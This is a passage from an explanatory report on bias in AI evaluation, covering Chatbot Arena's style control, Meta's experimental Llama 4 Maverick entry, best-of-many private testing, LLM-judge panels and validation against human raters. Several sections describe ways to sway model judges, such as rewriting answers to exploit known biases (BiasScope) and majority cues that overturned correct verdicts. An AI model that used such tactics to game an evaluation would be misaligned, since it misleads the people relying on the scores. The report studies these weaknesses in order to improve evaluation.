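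The votes from ordinary chats contain a possible sign of this. Arena found that a model had an advantage if it came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Users may have recognised a familiar tone and stayed loyal to it. But someone who chose to talk to Claude may just like how Claude writes, and a model may continue a conversation more smoothly when a related model began it. Arena's rating formula now includes a term that corrects for the advantage, whatever its cause, and another that corrects for these users' tendency to prefer the answer on the left.

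Arena also discards votes from conversations in which users tried to find out which model was answering. Such votes made up less than 4% of the total when Arena strengthened the filter in July 2025. Determined users can still defeat the blinding.

Hiding names doesn't help voters check facts either. Voters often ask questions they can't answer themselves, and Arena gives them no reference answer. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. The judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

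Surge AI, which sells rival evaluations, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer made up a quote from Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. The 52% seems too high to be typical, because Surge AI would have disagreed with about half of votes cast at random, and Arena's votes generally rank stronger models above weaker ones.

### Adding style to the formula

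In August 2024 the research group that then ran the site introduced a correction called style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes. It adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry formula. With one such term, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γz))

where z is the difference in style between the two answers and γ is the effect of that difference on the vote. The analyst estimates γ from the votes along with the models' strengths, a and b.

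LMSYS used four style features, each with its own z and γ: the answer's length in tokens (words or word fragments) and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. For each feature f, z starts from the ratio

(f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)

so that an extra 20 tokens counts for a lot when the other answer has 20, and for very little when it has 500. LMSYS then rescaled the ratios to make the four effects comparable.

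Suppose A and B meet 2,000 times. In half of these contests their answers are equally long, and in the other half A's answer is longer by one unit of z:

| | Contests | Wins for A |
|---|---|---|
| Equal length | 1,000 | 490 |
| A's answer longer (z = 1) | 1,000 | 550 |

The ordinary formula uses only A's overall win rate of 52%, which puts A 14 Elo points ahead. The formula with a length term fits both rows. The first row gives a − b = ln(490/510) = −0.04, which puts A 7 points behind. The second gives a − b + γ = ln(550/450) = 0.20, so γ is 0.24, and a longer answer is worth about 42 points.

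LMSYS's real estimate for length was close to this. It also fitted the formula with only some of the features:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |

Length mattered far more than formatting. The formatting effects look larger in the second row probably because long answers tend to contain more lists and headings, so the formatting terms include some of the effect of length when the formula omits it.

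The correction changed many models' places in the overall ranking, where several models could share a rank:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
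| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

LMSYS reported that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall place did not change. On a subset of harder questions, it rose from fourth to third, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first. By October 2026, the style-controlled ranking was the text leaderboard's default view, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*.

### Does style control remove real quality?

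Style control treats any advantage correlated with length as an effect of length. In the example above, A's longer answers may have won more often partly because they covered more. If half of the length effect reflected better answers, A should be about 3.5 Elo points ahead over the 2,000 contests, but style control puts it 7 behind. LMSYS acknowledged the problem, noting that an answer that explains its reasoning step by step may be both longer and better.

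The estimate of γ can also be too small. If models write longer answers when they are less likely to be correct, the lower average quality of those answers hides some of the voters' preference for length.

LMSYS opened its post by asking why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low, "when anecdotal experience suggests otherwise". Style control lowered GPT-4o mini and raised Claude, as the anecdotes would predict. But most people with such anecdotes presumably knew which model they were using, so their opinions are a poor standard for correcting blind votes. Better evidence for style control is that two of the three models that fell furthest, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, were small, cheap versions of larger ones. A developer can more easily teach a small model to format its answers like a large one than give it the same knowledge.

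The formula also assumes that style has the same effect on every question. In August 2025 Arena noticed that style affected votes differently when models searched the web, and it made the ordinary formula the default again on its search leaderboard while it investigated.

LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials, which would give better estimates. Arena could remove the formatting from one randomly chosen answer in each pair and see how many votes that answer lost. Even then, some of the loss might be deserved, because headings and lists can make an answer easier to use. Length would be harder to test, since shortening an answer usually removes some of its content.

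### Emojis and a cheerful tone

Arena later tried adding the number of emojis and the tone of each answer to the formula. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which had a more subdued style, rose.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to a lead of 100 Elo points. These are raw win rates, so part of the lead may be because the more positive models were also better. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena suggests that this happens when users ask a chatbot to make fun of them. Those users wanted the negative tone, so correcting for tone can remove credit that a model deserves.

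None of these features measures how confident an answer sounds, although confident wording also gets higher ratings. Arena planned to add the tone controls to every category, but its current FAQ mentions only style control.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. In its announcement, Meta gave a leaderboard score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which ranked second behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users soon noticed that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled replies seen on the leaderboard, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the public version ranked 32nd when the leaderboard's operator tested it.

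Arena's operator published more than 2,000 contests involving Meta's experimental model, in which the model gave long, heavily formatted answers. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the operator said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model had been customised to optimise for human preference.

Meta replied that it experiments with many custom versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that Meta had trained the models on test questions, and said users were seeing uneven quality because some services had not finished setting the models up. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't specifically forbid custom versions and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist,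 later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

Style control lowered the experimental version only from second to fifth, so length and formatting explain little of its lead over the public version. Voters may have liked its emojis and enthusiasm, which style control didn't measure, or its answers may have been better in substance. The 30-place gap exaggerates the difference, because many models had similar scores.

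If voters couldn't tell that they were rating a Meta model, reputation didn't affect their votes. But because of the misleading label, people who later read the leaderboard credited the public model with votes that a different model had won.

### Choosing the best of many private tests

Meta had tested many more versions than the one it announced. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million contests and 243 models. The researchers identified 27 unreleased Meta models on the main leaderboard in the period before Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. They found none from academic laboratories. Developers saw the results privately, and the operator published scores only for models that their developers released. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

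Singh and colleagues argue that this lets a developer keep its luckiest score. If a developer submits several equally good versions, and each rating has an independent random error with standard deviation s, the highest of ten ratings will be 1.54s too high on average, and the highest of fifty will be 2.25s too high. For a model facing equally strong opponents, s is about 11 Elo points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000, so the top-rated of fifty such versions with 3,000 votes each would gain about 14 points by luck. In its reply, Arena estimated the gain in this case at about 11 points.

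Singh and colleagues' simulation gave much larger gains. One passage of the paper reports about 100 points from testing ten versions, while another reports about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objected that such results depend entirely on how much the simulated ratings vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The two gains would require s to be about 65 and 27, respectively, so luck in the voting can't explain them.

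The researchers also submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped, and a gap of 17 points is about what chance would produce. But a developer who is allowed to withhold the lower score still benefits from the difference.

As Arena correctly says, this kind of luck fades as a released model collects new votes. But the versions a developer tests usually differ. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, a gap that is probably not all chance. If voters really prefer one version, its advantage will last however many votes it gets. With 27 attempts, a developer can look for the version whose style best suits Arena's voters.

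Arena considers such selection useful because it thinks a benchmark should help people find the best model. That is a good defence if Arena's voters want what other users want and can recognise a correct answer. Willison objected that leaving scores unpublished also prevents people from seeing how well a company's other attempts did.

Arena also denied having a secret policy, pointing out that LMSYS (2024) had published rules for testing unreleased models in March of that year. But Arena promised to state explicitly that every developer could test several versions, which suggests the old rules had not made this clear.

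### Who gets the data

Every contest also gives developers data about what Arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together accounted for 29.7%. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's contests, while the highest daily figure for the small developer Reka was 3.3%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

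It also objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave their share as 40.9%. The dispute is mostly about definitions, because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. The paper's shares for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%.

To find out how much the data might help, the researchers trained a small model three times with different amounts of it. They then compared its answers to 500 difficult Arena questions with those of Llama 3.1 8B, using GPT-4o as the judge:

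| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena questions | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena pointed out that no people voted in this experiment, so it doesn't show how much a model would gain on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues note that model rankings on these questions correlate 98.6% with Arena's own. But that correlation may not hold for a model trained on similar questions, and GPT-4o may have rewarded a style the model had picked up from the data. Some of the gain would probably carry over to human voters, since people often ask the same things. Of the questions Cohere received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January.

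### What Arena has changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations, and the 2026 rules clearly adopt one of them:

| Recommendation | Rule in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Developers still receive private results, and unreleased models have no public score |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, as far as capacity allows |
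| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such quota |
| Choose pairings that reduce uncertainty fastest | Usually equal chances for public models, with more contests for new and leading ones |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

The list addresses a problem the researchers had found, which was that 205 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although the official list named only 47. A retired model keeps a rating based on the questions people asked while it was active, and those questions change over time. The share of questions in English fell from over 80% in 2023 to about half in early 2025.

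In its reply, Arena had also promised that if a developer tested more than ten models at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. The rule that took effect in September 2025 is broader but vaguer. It marks the score of any model that voters first saw anonymously as "preliminary" until the model has "enough" fresh votes. Readers can tell from the label that luck may have affected the score, but not how many versions the developer tried.

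Arena also now requires developers who want a public score for a model before its release to confirm in writing that the released model will be identical, a rule that would have applied to Llama 4. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can test the new version. Developers may still choose the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, which can change the model's tone even if the model itself stays the same.

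Since July 2026, Arena has also ranked models without asking voters, according to its *Product Changelog*. It uses reward models based on millions of its users' preferences. These models may reproduce voters' preference for long or cheerful answers and even exaggerate it, as an earlier reward model exaggerated raters' mild dislike of hedging.

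## Sports safeguards and AI evaluation practice compared

Arena is one of several kinds of evaluation now in use, and their safeguards differ. For OpenAI's test *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts compare AI models' work with a human professional's on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) uses a Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to compare research proposals by four other models. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, describes two more tests in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, both judged by language models. GDPval-AA is the firm's own version of OpenAI's test, and Harvey LAB-AA covers legal work. The official guideline in the table is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European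 Union.

A dash means that the description of the procedure doesn't cover the point.

| Procedure | Model names | Order of answers | Judges | Control of style | Checks on judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Hidden | — | Human experts | None | Agreement between experts |
| Arena | Hidden until the vote | Correction for position in votes from ordinary chats | The public | Statistical | Filter for votes by users who tried to identify a model |
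| *What Proves You Wrong* | Hidden | Both orders | One model that doesn't compete | Fixed format with six fields | Order sensitivity, comparison with people |
| GDPval-AA | Hidden | Random | Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which also compete | — | — |
| Harvey LAB-AA | Absent from the judge's prompt | Judges see one answer at a time | Models from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic | — | Self-preference check, with "minimal bias" reported |
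| Network guideline | — | — | Several judges suggested | — | Advice to check graders for bias |

The guideline is the least specific of the six. The Network advises evaluators to compare a language-model judge's verdicts with human verdicts on a representative sample and to keep the judge's logs, but its advice on such judges doesn't cover names or answer order. The guideline builds on a draft of voluntary US guidance, which NIST opened for comment in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

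GDPval-AA used a single judge until June 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. Each comparison now goes to one of three models, so no company's model decides every match, but each verdict still comes from only one model. In Harvey LAB-AA, all three judges mark every criterion and the firm averages their marks.

### Ten safeguards side by side

| Safeguard | Evidence from sport | Counterpart in AI evaluation |
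|---|---|---|
| Hidden identity | Indirect. Skaters placed higher with judges who knew them | Answers without names |
| Random order | Moderate. Gymnasts gained no clear advantage from going late when lots set the order | Random order, or both orders |
| Separate panels for separate qualities | Weak. A gymnastics champion can still gain on both scores | Separate scores for accuracy, presentation and so on |
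| Several judges and trimmed means | Good against one extreme judge, poor against a shared bias | Panels of models |
| Withholding other scores | Fairly strong. Judges of vaults conformed after seeing colleagues' marks | A new conversation for each verdict |
| Public marks | Weak. Zitzewitz found no sign that secrecy reduced favouritism, but couldn't show that it did harm | Published verdicts and judge logs |
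| Monitoring and selection | Moderate. National bias in skating fell as the ISU reviewed judges more closely | Tests of judges for known biases |
| Instruments | Strong. Pitch cameras reveal errors that all umpires share | Tasks with checkable answers |
| Challenges | Moderate. Players won 54% of challenges to pitch calls but left most errors unchallenged | Human review of disputed verdicts |
| Awareness and training | Mixed. Basketball referees' racial bias disappeared after publicity, but instructions failed in skating | Practice for raters, warnings in prompts |

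Removing every name eliminates the label effect, but Ansari and colleagues found that self-preference remains. Official advice should tell evaluators to check that no name reaches the judge through a filename or the answer itself. This would close the main gap in practice, which is smaller and easier to fix than self-preference.

Answer order still affects current judges. In a test listed in April 2026 by the newsletter writer Mikhail Doroshenko, even the least order-sensitive of 27 models changed 19.8% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. Suppose that position decides 20% of a judge's verdicts and that model A deserves to win 70% of the others. With random order, A wins

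0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 66%

of the time, and its lead shrinks from 147 Elo points to 115. Running both orders and counting each reversal as a tie gives the same 66%, but it removes the luck of the draw and shows how often position mattered. *What Proves You Wrong* instead reports order-sensitive pairs separately and leaves them out of the ranking. That avoids the shrinkage, but position probably decides close pairs most often, so leaving them out may exaggerate the differences between models.

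Separate scores are useful only if they can disagree, and sometimes they do. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) describes two systems that wrote research answers for TREC, a long-running series of tests of search technology. In the first batch, human assessors rated one system 150 points above the other, which on the Elo scale means winning about 70% of the time, although it covered fewer of the required facts. The higher-rated system came out ahead on 13 of 17 topics. In the second batch, the comparison by topic was inconclusive.

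Many evaluations ask for separate scores but have the same judge give them all. Clinicians in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compared each pair of answers on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness. One strong impression could influence all five judgments, as may have happened with skating's component marks. Artificial Analysis's test of office work, AA-Briefcase, is closer to gymnastics, which uses separate judging panels. One set of models checks a list of requirements and another compares analysis and presentation, but both sets come from the same three companies.

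Withholding earlier scores is easier in AI evaluation than in sport, since an evaluator can start a new conversation for each verdict. Kapetanovic and colleagues' work is good evidence that withholding them matters. In JudgeBiasBench, Zhou and colleagues used cues about what the majority preferred to overturn 19.5% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts and 15.1% of DeepSeek-R1's, although inconsistency probably explains some of these reversals.

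Some procedures still show one judge another's work. To find false statements in legal documents, Artificial Analysis has one model list possible errors and a second model uphold or dismiss each one. The second model can correct false alarms but doesn't look for errors the first one missed, so if the first is lenient towards a familiar style, the second won't make up for it.

Publishing verdicts lets outsiders look for biases that the evaluator missed, as researchers did with the marks published under skating judges' names. The Network advises evaluators to keep judge logs but doesn't ask them to publish any. Developers could also train a model on published verdicts to suit the judge, a risk that skating doesn't face. Singh and colleagues' experiment with Arena data suggests that this would work.

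*BiasScope*, an existing test of language-model judges, automates the search for new biases. A strong model rewrites the worse of two answers to appeal to a known bias, asks the judge to explain any mistakes it then makes, and looks in the explanations for further biases. The method keeps a new bias if the judge makes more errors on a separate set of answers rewritten to exploit it. The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open models. Because any rise in errors counts, some of these may be due to chance. On a harder test built with the same method, four of five strong models did no better than guessing, but that test was designed to mislead them and doesn't show how often they err in ordinary use.

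Evaluators could use such results to choose their judges, as the ISU plans to do with its rankings. More commonly, they check whether judges agree. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used a small Google model as its only judge and reported that, among three models, each pair gave exactly the same verdict in 72–77% of cases. Like the ratings used in skating and gymnastics, this measures closeness to other judges rather than accuracy.

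In AI evaluation, tasks with checkable answers are the closest equivalent to baseball's cameras. Test suites, programs and a grading server score 40% of Artificial Analysis' main index without a language-model judge. In the firm's data-analysis test, a program can also correct a judge that rejects a correct number, but not one that accepts a wrong number, so it doesn't correct a judge that is too generous to some models. There is no equivalent instrument for qualities such as tone, usefulness and presentation.

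There is little evidence on training raters. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), raters first practised on five questions with sample answers already marked from 1 to 5. This resembles the preview that made Fasold's handball coaches less cautious, but every rater practised, so the study can't show whether it helped. Warnings in prompts have had mixed results with model judges. Nobody appears to have tested whether training makes human raters less sensitive to a model's name.

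### When the style reveals the author

AI evaluators can hide which model wrote an answer, which gives them a large advantage over sports, where judges can see who is competing. They lose part of this advantage when the answer itself reveals the model. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from filenames but didn't alter style or content, and they acknowledge that experts may have recognised some models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

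GDPval graders compared each model's work with a human professional's, so they could be biased if they could tell AI from human work, even without recognising the particular model. The experts in Wang and colleagues' study could usually tell the two apart. If half the GDPval graders recognised AI work and were therefore ten points less likely to rate it at least equal to the professional's, a model that would have scored 52.6% without this bias would get 47.6%, the score of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1. Graders who expected AI work to be good could equally be biased in its favour.

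Removing clues to who produced an answer can also remove part of what the judge is supposed to assess. The clinical study made its comparison of answers with citations secondary because the sources and citation style might reveal the vendor. But two of the five qualities it assessed, the authority of the sources and how easily a reader can verify the answer, depend on citations. In GDPval, Claude did well partly because of its formatting and slide layouts, which matter to people who use the slides.

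In *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the competing models judge one another after the evaluators remove names and, where possible, stylistic markers. This should reduce the influence of headings and stock openings, but it can't remove familiar phrasing, which may explain much of the preference for related models that Awuni and colleagues found.

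Evaluators could at least measure how well their blinding works by asking graders to guess the source after each verdict. If the guesses are no better than chance, reputation can't have had much influence. Accurate guesses would be harder to interpret, since graders may recognise AI work by its faults.

### Panels of models that make the same mistakes

Panels work best when the judges make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

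If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only 1/0.39, or 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

Some of these "errors" are debatable, because when people split 55 to 45, a model that sides with the minority counts as wrong. But Kohli found a similar value of 2.0 on a test in which judges picked the better of two answers. Weighting the more accurate judges more heavily, or combining votes in other established ways, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

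Kohli also reports that the best single judge matched or beat the panel. On the main test, the panel got 72.0% right and the best judge 71.8%. On two other tests, the best judge was ahead by 6.5 and 2.5 points. This comparison is a little unfair to panels because an evaluator doesn't know beforehand which judge will be best. A judge picked at random from the nine would get 67.5% on the main test on average, 4.5 points less than the panel.

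*SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 judges, each a different combination of model and prompt, to check product descriptions for online shops. The panel was more accurate than any individual judge, although correlated errors made its 21 votes equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a model from a new family helps more than adding a new prompt.

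For reputation bias, even these figures are too optimistic. Let b be a bias that all judges share, and let σ² be the variance of each judge's other errors. The expected squared error of the panel's average is then

b² + σ²[r + (1 − r)/k]

With a correlation of 0.39, going from one judge to nine reduces the second term by 54% and leaves b² unchanged. Trimming the marks doesn't help, as the skating example showed. b can't be estimated from the number of effective votes, because adding the same amount to every mark doesn't change a correlation. Judges may well share biases, since all five in Soumik's study preferred markdown and all three in Saraf and colleagues' study voted less often for posts labelled "Gemini".

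A panel drawn from competing companies can also favor those companies over everyone else. Suppose each judge gives its own family an extra 6.7 percentage points, the average that Awuni and colleagues found in older open models. With one OpenAI judge, an OpenAI model would gain about 47 Elo points against an equally good DeepSeek model. If judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each decided a third of the matches, the gain would fall to 15 points, but Google and Anthropic models would get it too.

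An evaluator can avoid this by excluding judges from matches that involve their own model family, much as *Taste or Strategy?* recommends for skating judges and their compatriots. Each match involves at most two families, so a panel drawn from three families always includes a neutral judge. But Claude alone would decide every match between OpenAI and Google models. Adding judges from a fourth or fifth family would reduce this reliance on Claude.

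Disagreement within a panel can also trigger a human review, as *Who judges the judges?* (2026) proposes for checking whether AI systems comply with regulations. This roughly resembles a baseball player's challenge, except that no one with a stake in the result has to ask for it. Kohli's panel was wrong on 280 of 1,000 sentence pairs. The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs, including 29 of the errors. These figures suggest that sending every disputed pair to people would expose the other 251 errors, but people would have to review 681 pairs, and the review would miss the 29 errors that all the judges shared.

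### Judges validated against people

The standard check on a language-model judge is how often it agrees with human raters. Patwardhan and colleagues built an experimental judge for GDPval that agreed with experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% between experts. Chance would give about 50%, so the judge was about three quarters of the way from guessing to human agreement. However, the judge was based on OpenAI's GPT-5 and agreed with experts less often when grading capable OpenAI models, which the overall figure doesn't show. Evaluators should report agreement separately for each family of models being judged.

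Agreement can also make a judge look better than the people it imitates. For *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), five annotators, four of them authors of the paper, checked a judge's scores on 198 outputs. The judge's correlation with the annotators' average was 0.56 for how technical an answer was and 0.42 for how helpful it was. Both figures were higher than the correlations between individual annotators. The paper explains that averaging three annotators removes some of their individual noise. If annotators correlate with each other at r, a judge exactly as noisy as one of them will correlate with the average of three at

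r / √((1 + 2r)/3)

If r is 0.40, this gives 0.52. A judge can therefore seem to beat human agreement by a wide margin even if it is no better than one person.

The more serious problem is that people may be consistently wrong. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers and choose correctly in 90, but pick the worse answer in the other ten because it is longer. A language-model judge that is always right agrees with them 90% of the time, while one that shares their bias toward length agrees 100% of the time and scores higher in validation. Gymnastics has the same problem, since a judge who resists a shared bias gets a poor rating.

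Research cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that fake references and rich formatting sway both human raters and language-model judges. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that raters sometimes have no settled opinion and produce one only because someone asked. Agreement with such answers is weak evidence of quality.

Validation against people can expose a bias that only models have. In the EMBER study, for example, hedging misled GPT-4o far more than people. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* cites other work reporting that models also favour long answers more than people do. A comparison with human verdicts should reveal both problems if the sample contains enough relevant cases.

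To find the shared biases, evaluators need some pairs whose correct verdict doesn't depend on taste. They could add a known error to one copy of an answer, or give identical answers different labels. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, goes partway by testing how its judge responds to controlled changes in quality, in addition to comparing the judge with people on 80 pairs of reports. The extra test is valuable because 80 pairs is a small sample. At 70% agreement, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way.

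### What it would cost, and the case against

Many of the missing safeguards are cheap when the judge is a language model:

| Missing safeguard | Extra cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Use a judge from neither contestant's family | Almost none with three or more families | One judge may decide all matches between two companies |
| Run both orders | Twice as many verdicts | Random order already balances the average |
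| Report results by judge and contestant family | A short analysis of existing data | Small samples will produce false alarms |
| Test the judge with false names | About 2,100 verdicts | Unnecessary if no name can reach the judge |
| Ask human graders to guess the source | A few seconds per comparison | Graders may start looking for clues |
| Add pairs with known faults to the validation set | Perhaps a few days' work | Planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones |

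Popov's results suggest using about 70 texts for the test with false names. Judging each text ten times with its own name, ten times with a rival's name and ten times with no name takes 2,100 verdicts, which would cost about $105 at five cents each.

Human judgement is far more expensive. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 across the 220 tasks. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so a separate panel for presentation could add about 2,000 hours of expert work per model. Sending two thirds of a panel's verdicts to human reviewers would also remove much of the reason for using language-model judges.

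There is a good argument that rankings don't need most of these safeguards. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) took five benchmarks with known answers and had a small OpenAI model choose between two models' answers without seeing the correct one. They ranked the models by Bradley-Terry ratings computed from these choices and compared the rankings with the models' accuracy. On four benchmarks, only 6–9% of model pairs were in the wrong order. On the fifth, 20% were, compared with 38% when the same judge marked answers as right or wrong instead. Correcting for style and for the judge's preference for its own family made little difference to the rankings.

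If biases barely change the rankings, a developer choosing between models might do better to spend money on more test questions than on correcting for bias. Extra corrections can also remove real differences in quality from the scores, as style control may do. A small audit can give false reassurance if it tests only the biases its designers thought of.

The questions in Remeli and Hardt's study all had correct answers, and the prompt asked the judge which answer was more likely to be correct. A judge comparing essays or advice has no such standard. The ranking also included only models whose accuracy differed by at least one percentage point, although Remeli and Hardt report that this had a limited effect. On one benchmark with ten models, four of the 45 pairs were still in the wrong order, which would matter to a buyer choosing between the two models in one of those pairs. The judge's prompt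 contained no model names, so the results do not support showing them.

Remeli and Hardt also accept that style and bias can distort absolute measurements. A claim that a model matches human experts half the time depends on the model's exact win rate, not its rank. Training a reward model is even more demanding, because the reward model learns from individual verdicts. In almost 60% of their comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to choose on something other than correctness. Many of those choices can average out in a ranking, but a reward model may learn from them what a good answer should look like.
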